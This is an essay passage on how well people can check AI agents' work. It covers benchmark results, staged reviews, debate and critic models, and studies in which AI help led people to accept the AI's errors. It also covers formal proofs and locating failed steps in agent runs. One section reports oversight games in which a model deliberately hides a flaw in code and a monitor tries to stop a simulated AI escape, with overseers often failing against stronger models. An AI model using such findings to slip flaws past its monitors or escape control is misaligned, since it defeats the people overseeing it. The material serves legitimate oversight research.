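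Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with higher standards and reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. An average score can't exceed the share of changes that clear the blocking criteria, so at least 49% of Fable 5.2's changes cleared them, and up to about half would have met a firm objection.

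Weaker models' scores fell much further than Opus 5.5's. Gemini 4 Argon went from 47.5% to 26.3%, and SWE-2 went from 50.0% to 23.9%. The gap between Opus 5.5 and SWE-2 was under 5 points on the old version and almost 22 on the new one. As with document editing, results on smaller tasks were a poor guide to results on larger ones. The new version also has stricter grading and different kinds of task, so task size explains only part of the fall.

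### How often long work succeeds

Records of paid and professional work give a rough idea of the error rate (q) on long, one-off jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI agents' work on paid projects with a professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about six times the original rate, but its q was still 84%.

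If a person reviews the agent's result once and redoes the whole project when it fails, trying the agent first saves time on average only if the review time, as a share of the time needed to do the project by hand, is less than the agent's success rate. At a 15.8% success rate, handing over a 100-hour project saves time if the review takes less than about 16 hours. In GDPval, review took 27% of the time that professionals needed by hand. At that ratio, an agent has to succeed on more than 27% of projects to save time, unless people can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

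Epoch AI's tests of its own work gave similar results for later models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch AI would judge an employee, but Hong and colleagues write that every task would have needed revision or rejection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in a later round.

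Models did become good enough at one task, making basic charts, for Epoch AI to take it out of the test and partly automate it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt. This is how the first camp thinks progress will go. But a chart takes only a moment to check by eye, so this was also one of the tasks best suited to delegation.

### Checking at the right moments

People can check a project in stages. If they divide the 100-step project from the first table into ten parts of 10 steps, and a reliable check catches and corrects any error before the next part begins, the average number of spoilt steps falls from 37 to about 5. A model that made a tenth as many errors would do about as well with a single check at the end. Dividing the work can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the model, if ten small checks don't take much longer than one big one.

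Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested something like this in social science research. Their AI agents carried out complete studies with four large datasets, including a British health survey and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In one version, the AI did everything from the research question to the conclusions. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a human had to approve the research question, the method for identifying cause and effect, and the final publication. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions for the steps they shared.

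In the main experiment, 72% of the 100 runs without the controls had at least one critical failure, compared with 16% of the 100 runs with them. Another 80 runs suggested that the fixed code and the human decisions each helped on their own. The failure rate fell most, from 88% to 16%, on the Qing registers, which appear in almost no published medical research and were probably the least familiar to the model.

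The human decisions kept some failures from spreading but didn't prevent them. Three experts found that 35% of the studies with the controls still had no credible basis for claims about cause and effect. That share is higher than the overall failure rate, probably because a study that a person stopped didn't count as a failure. A stopped study wastes the agent's work, but its errors go no further.

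Zhu and colleagues designed the controlled system themselves, and they didn't measure how long people spent on their decisions. The controls prevented 56 failures per 100 studies, so if each failure would later take up 10 hours of someone's time, the controls are worthwhile as long as they take less than 5.6 hours per study. Three decisions could well take less than that, especially if the fixed code is reusable.

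Kirgis and colleagues' agents made their most harmful choices in the first ten hours, so a short human review on the first day might have helped more than a long one at the end. An early review would not have guaranteed a good paper, because the reviewer would have had to recognise a poor direction before seeing any results.

Dividing a project into parts has limits when the parts depend on each other. In Laban and colleagues' test, edits that restructured a whole document, such as splitting and merging it, caused much more damage than local changes. In METR's study, some of the AI changes broke code elsewhere in the project, which a check of the changed part alone could miss. So a person who divides a project still has to check how the parts fit together.

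### Do finding time and damage grow faster than the task?

The limited data on damage are mixed. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 had lost 8.6% of the content in 1,000-token documents and 40.1% in 10,000-token documents, so the longer documents lost about 47 times as much content per document.

Damage grew much more slowly with the number of edits than the formula for spoilt steps would have predicted. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content after 2 interactions and 28.5% after 20, so ten times as many interactions caused five times the loss. In a longer run, it lost about 41% after 100 interactions. One likely reason is that each edit was a separate request, so an error in one didn't send the next in the wrong direction, as it can in a research project.

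These figures come from one model, and they measure lost content, not the time needed to fix the errors. The amount lost also doesn't determine the harm, since one wrong dose in a prescription does more harm than a thousand wrong entries in an archive that nobody reads. Still, the figures suggest that people who want to delegate more should hand over more small documents before larger ones.

Nobody seems to have timed people looking for errors in agents' work of different lengths. The closest comparison is between GDPval and the shadow evaluations, where in-depth grading took days, according to Kirgis and colleagues. The human authors had spent months on the same questions, so review may have taken a smaller share of the time people spent on the work than it did in GDPval. If so, review time would grow more slowly than the length of the work, which would favour the first camp.

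However, the graders already knew the subject from months of their own work, so they had little context to rebuild. They also had an easier job than most people who delegate, because a few serious flaws are enough to reject a paper, whereas approving one means being reasonably sure that none remain. The agents' papers were poor enough that the verdict was never in doubt. Review could take much longer once agents write papers that are nearly good enough, because reviewers would have to go through the experiments one by one, as Epoch AI's researchers already had to.

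## Can AI help with checking keep pace with AI doing the work?

Epoch AI's researchers had to read through their agents' experiments one by one because they had no other way to know which results to trust. If another AI could do most of that reading, the finding time (κ) might stay short even as agents' work grew longer, and the loss from delegating would shrink on hard work as well as easy work. Scalable oversight researchers have pursued this idea for about a decade. So far, AI help has worked well when it gave checkers something they could confirm quickly, but much less well when it only added another opinion.

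### Making judging easier than doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. A business strategy has no such test, and judging one may take as much skill as writing it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described scalable oversight as the problem of training an AI well with limited human judgement, and was mainly concerned with a shortage of time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) restated the problem for systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs, where the checkers also lack ability. The sports club's treasurer lacks the time to check a long column of figures and the ability to check work that depends on an unfamiliar tax rule.

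Bowman and colleagues also proposed a way to study the second problem before such systems exist. Researchers pick tasks that specialists can do but that ordinary people and current AI cannot, let ordinary people attempt them with AI help, and check the results against the specialists' answers.

Most proposed methods break a hard judgement into easier ones. An AI critic would read the treasurer's accounts and report, for example, that entry 14 lists £86 where the receipt shows £68. The treasurer then only has to confirm that claim instead of searching a whole season's entries.

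Task decomposition would split the question "are these accounts right?" into smaller ones, such as whether each entry matches its receipt and whether the columns add up. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing this in layers, with AI helpers trained on simpler judgements helping people make harder ones.

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. One might argue that the accounts are ready to file, while the other quotes a tax rule it says they break. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, because the opponent needs to expose only one bad step. If so, a debate could reveal errors the treasurer would not have found alone.

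### When a critic helps

A critic can be useful even if most of its warnings are wrong. In Lijo's example, an escaped error loses 600 minutes, and a task is worth checking if the chance of an error is above 0.85%. Suppose the AI gets 10 tasks in 1,000 wrong, and a critic flags 8 of those plus 5% of the 990 correct ones. Each flag takes 10 minutes to look into. Only 14% of the flagged tasks contain an error, but that is far above 0.85%, so they are worth checking. Among the unflagged tasks the rate is 0.2%, so the person can skip them. The average loss is 1.9 minutes per task, compared with 5.9 for a careful checker without the critic, and 2 errors escape per 1,000 tasks instead of 8.5.

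That assumes people keep reading the warnings when six out of seven are false, and that the critic can find errors the checker would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the second assumption with AI in every role. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In some runs the judge saw only the solver's defence of its answer, and in others it also saw a critic's comments.

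In three of the five pairs of models, the critic's help led the judge to accept wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did much less checking of its own when it had a critic's comments to read, and treated them as testimony to summarise. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

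Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and every task had a known answer. But the three pairs that benefited were the most capable, which suggests that critics become more useful as models improve. However, Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

### Does the checker improve as fast as the worker?

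Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this race in four games between an AI overseer and an AI trying to get something past it. In one game a judge chose between two debaters, and in another a reviewer looked for a flaw that a model had deliberately hidden in a program. The others were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and a simulation in which a monitor tried to stop an AI escaping from a company. Each model got a score for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

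p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's score and H is its opponent's. With equal scores the overseer wins half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They argue that skill in a role stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when there is nothing left to gain. The slope of the line is how many points of skill a model gains for each point of general ability.

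Skill at checking and skill at doing the work can rise at different rates as general ability improves, so equal gains in general ability can change the odds. Suppose a checker and a worker start level and both gain 400 points of general ability. If each point adds 1 point to the checker's skill and 0.5 to the worker's, the checker ends up 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. If those rates are reversed, the checker wins 24% of the time.

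In the debate game, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, at least on the main set of questions. In the game with hidden flaws, the model hiding the flaw gained more from general ability than the reviewer did. Stronger models were just more likely to produce a program that both worked and contained a flaw, and their flaws were no harder to spot.

Oversight was unreliable when the gap was large. The next table gives estimated success rates against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. These estimates assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one.

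| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's rate looks far better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary delegation, because the opponents were trying to deceive and most AI mistakes are not deliberate. On the other hand, the flaws hidden in the programs were often obvious to a human reader. Engels and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Elasky and colleagues, in which a big difference in ability helped, because a stronger model makes checking harder when it argues for a mistake and easier when it acts as the checker's critic.

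### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 human judges. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

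Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028). Other judges questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, which was wrong half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this set-up resembles ordinary chatbot use, though a chatbot normally argues for the answer it rates most likely, so it should be right more than half the time.

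Debate corrected some misconceptions, but people still chose correctly between two options only 57.6% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, and in a sample that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers in a weighted vote.

When AI models judged the same kind of question, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.07). So a debate between strong models doesn't reliably improve a weaker model's judgement, even when it improves a person's.

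### Help that made people agree with the AI

To catch an AI's mistakes, a person needs to be right on the questions the AI gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI help makes people better at this. It covers 3,957 questions from eight datasets, with tasks that include checking facts, spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and telling whether an AI is lying. The researchers recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgements, three for each question under each of three conditions. They took the most common of the three answers as the group's verdict.

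In one condition, people worked unaided. In another, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave them three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the third, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the three suggestions and 64.5% with the question in parts. But people with help did much worse on questions the AI got wrong. On questions Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with the suggestions. On questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the question in parts. On questions the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the suggestions and 11.5 points with the question in parts. The next table converts these results to numbers per 100 questions.

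| Kind of help | Questions the AI got wrong | Of those, people right unaided | Of those, people right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 35 | 13 | 7 |
| Question split into parts (Gemini) | 37 | 13 | 8 |

Splitting the question into parts slightly improved the answers, but it made human checking less effective, because people corrected 8 of the AI's errors instead of 13.

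The helpers' wrong answers seem to have been persuasive. When Sonnet's favoured suggestion was wrong and one of the other two was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one 11% of the time in the lie-detection questions and 16% in another set. When Gemini split questions about cultural knowledge into parts, it had already filled in 96% of them, so people were mostly looking over its answers. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans, falling from 89.7% unaided to 81.2% with suggestions and 84.9% with the question in parts.

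The comparison has important weaknesses. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random, so differences between the groups might explain part of the result. The helpers had no web search, but on two of the eight datasets the researchers compared people with versions of the models that could search, so the helper may have given worse advice than the AI it stood in for. This probably explains much of the 26-point drop on fact-checking questions when people saw suggested answers. Each kind of help used a different model, so the results don't show whether the method or the model made the difference. The participants were also not specialists.

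*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The model and more than 420 people answered 1,886 questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% the model scored alone. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was correct and 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong.

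Xu and colleagues found that splitting questions into parts worked better on work that divides naturally. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on looking up facts. It made no difference to detecting deception, because the parts covered what a conversation was about and none covered whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Splitting any task carries this risk, since the error may lie in how the parts fit together, as in the large software changes and restructured documents that agents handled badly.

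### Two models, the same mistakes

Help from AI might be less of a problem if a second model did the checking instead of people. That depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap in errors with a correlation that is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fall on the same questions. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between unaided people and a model.

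The chance that a second model is wrong where the first one is wrong follows from this number. If both models have error rate q and their errors have correlation r, it is

chance = q + r × (1 − q)

| Error rate of both models (q) | Second model also wrong, unrelated errors | Second model also wrong, correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 74% |
| 10% | 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 60% |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, a better second model would miss almost none of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.60, it fails on at least 60% of the questions the first one gets wrong, however good both become. The second model might still give a different wrong answer, and the disagreement would reveal a problem, but in medical genetics models often chose the same wrong answer. Nobody seems to have measured whether the correlation falls as models improve.

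The critic that caught 8 of the 10 errors in 1,000 tasks would catch only 4 if it shared 60% of the worker's blind spots. The loss would then rise from 1.9 to 4.2 minutes per task, which is still less than the 5.9 minutes a careful person working alone loses. Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots therefore seems justified, though it is a reason to expect less from AI checkers rather than to do without them.

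People's mistakes overlap less with AI's, so combining the two should help. If Shi and colleagues could always have picked whichever of Sonnet and the unaided group was right, accuracy would have been 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. None of the methods they tried reliably identified when to pick the person. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source, the best method for each scored an average of 0.3 points below using the better of the two alone.

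### Answers that come with evidence

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) shows AI help making people both faster and more accurate at finding errors in default judgment cases, in which a court decides for one side because the other never responded. The paper reports that up to 30,000 requests a year to the Los Angeles Superior Court for default judgments on debts need manual review, and that a court attorney has about four minutes for each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, in 10% the amount should have been lower, and 32% contained errors that should have been corrected before the court granted it.

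Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review case files, which average 55 pages, with or without their AI assistant. The assistant gives a recommendation on each of seven legal requirements. It picks out relevant passages before it writes its explanation, and it highlights them in the original document so that the reader can check them. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The biggest gains came on requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%.

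Shi and colleagues' participants also saw reasons for the AI's suggestions, but a reason is harder to check than a highlighted date on page 31. The court task suits AI help unusually well, because the law supplies the list of questions and nearly all the evidence is in the file. A highlighted quotation is less useful when a document is missing, since the reader would have to search the file to confirm that it isn't there.

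The assistant wouldn't save enough time for the court's attorneys to review cases carefully. Trained research assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes per case applying the full guidelines. If the assistant cut that by the same 25.9%, a case would still take over 10 minutes, more than twice the time the attorneys have. Better checking would therefore require either more staff or accepting the AI's recommendation on some requirements without checking it.

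### Proofs that a computer can check

For some work, people don't have to look for errors. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and then a proof that the program always does it. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this suits AI very well. It doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

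The drawback of machine-checked proofs used to be the labour of writing them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Georges Gonthier's computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, finished in 2005, took about 60,000 lines. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI can now do some of this work.

When a program comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification, a person can check the specification instead of the program. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* shows how much work this can save. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to check by hand. In September 2026, Claude produced a version that a computer can check, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) also reported. The theorem, that no positive whole numbers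 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, fits on one line. A reader who trusts the proof checker needs to confirm only that the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses have the intended meaning.

Specifications for software are easier to get wrong. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. A proof guarantees only what the specification states, so a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it gives the right answers.

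Within those limits, a proof changes how checking time grows with the size of the work. In the table of ten-hour tasks based on Lijo's example, the loss per hour doubled when the finding time grew three times faster than the task. The time it takes to read a specification depends on what the program has to guarantee. If a program ten times as long has to guarantee the same thing, a person can check it in the same time, provided an AI can write the longer proof. This is the best case for the view that better models eliminate the loss, because the models get better at the work that used to be slow.

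The approach doesn't extend to much office work, because nobody can write the specification. The treasurer could prove that the total equals the sum of the entries but not that an amount on a blurred receipt is right. There is also no agreed formula for readable code.

### Finding the wrong step in a long run

Agents leave a record of every step when they do long tasks, so an AI could in principle read the record to find where things went wrong. To measure how well AI can do this, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, built 12,326 failed runs. They made each one by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step, inserting one realistic error and letting the agent continue, so they knew exactly where it had gone wrong.

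*The verification divide*, a training module on AI at work, summarises results in which the best model found the failing step in 73.9% of text-based runs. The rate was 94% in short runs but only 50% in runs of more than 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 words. The model was much worse at identifying the type of error.

AI help saves a person a much smaller share of the reading on long runs, where it is less accurate at locating errors. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the error is equally likely to be at any of them, and the person will recognise it on reading it. Reading in order takes about 50 steps on average. If the person first checks a step named by an AI that is right 94% of the time, as on short runs, the average falls to about 4. If the AI is right half the time, as measured on long runs, the average is about 26.

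Real failures are probably harder to trace than inserted ones. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collected 1,140 long runs in which an agent had failed without inserted errors, and people marked the earliest decisive mistake in each, which was typically followed by 48 more steps. The best of five existing methods found the exact step 13.2% of the time, and a new method that reorganises the record for the model found it 24.1% of the time. By the same calculation, the person would still read 44 or 39 of the 100 steps, respectively. The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might do better. Counting only exact matches is also strict, since a guess two steps off would still save most of the reading.

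An AI checker seems to do better when it can run code as well as read it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best AI judge could run the agent's code and tests. It agreed with people about why software agents had failed almost as closely as people agreed with each other, scoring 0.83 against 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker models tended to blame the task for the agent's mistakes.

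All of these tests used runs that had already failed, so the checker only had to find where or why. A person who receives a finished research report doesn't know whether it contains an error, and a checker that always names a faulty step would give them a false lead on every sound report. Liu and colleagues note that failures become subtler as agents improve, so a checker's score on current failures may overstate how well it will do on later ones.

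### Where checking is now cheap

The experiments suggest that checking takes little effort when the AI can deliver something that a program can confirm or a person can confirm at a glance. The next table sorts some kinds of delegated work on that basis.

| Work | Quick check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, and program properties that someone can state exactly | A proof checker | Whether the statement says what they wanted |
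| Code with thorough tests | Running the tests | Readability, and effects the tests don't cover |
| Answers found in a known set of documents | A highlighted passage | Whether anything is missing |
| Long runs by agents | A suspected step, often the wrong one on long runs | Most of the run |
| Open-ended research, strategy and advice | None | Nearly everything |

In the first two rows, checking can keep pace with better models because a computer does the part that grows with the size of the work. In the third, checking gets faster but still takes longer when there are more documents. In the last two, checking depends on the opinion of another model or a person, and the evidence so far doesn't show either improving as fast as the agents' work gets longer.

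The methods are also least proven in those last two rows. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says it is too early to rank debate, layered AI evaluators and step-by-step supervision for agents in real use, because open-ended work often lacks steps with a right answer. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight methods in production.

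Some work can move up the table if people ask for it in a different form. A manager who wants to know why sales fell could ask for the analysis as a program that runs on the original data, with each conclusion linked to the figure that supports it. A colleague could then rerun the program and check the links in minutes. Someone would still need to judge the choice of data and the interpretation, as in the consultants' brand case.
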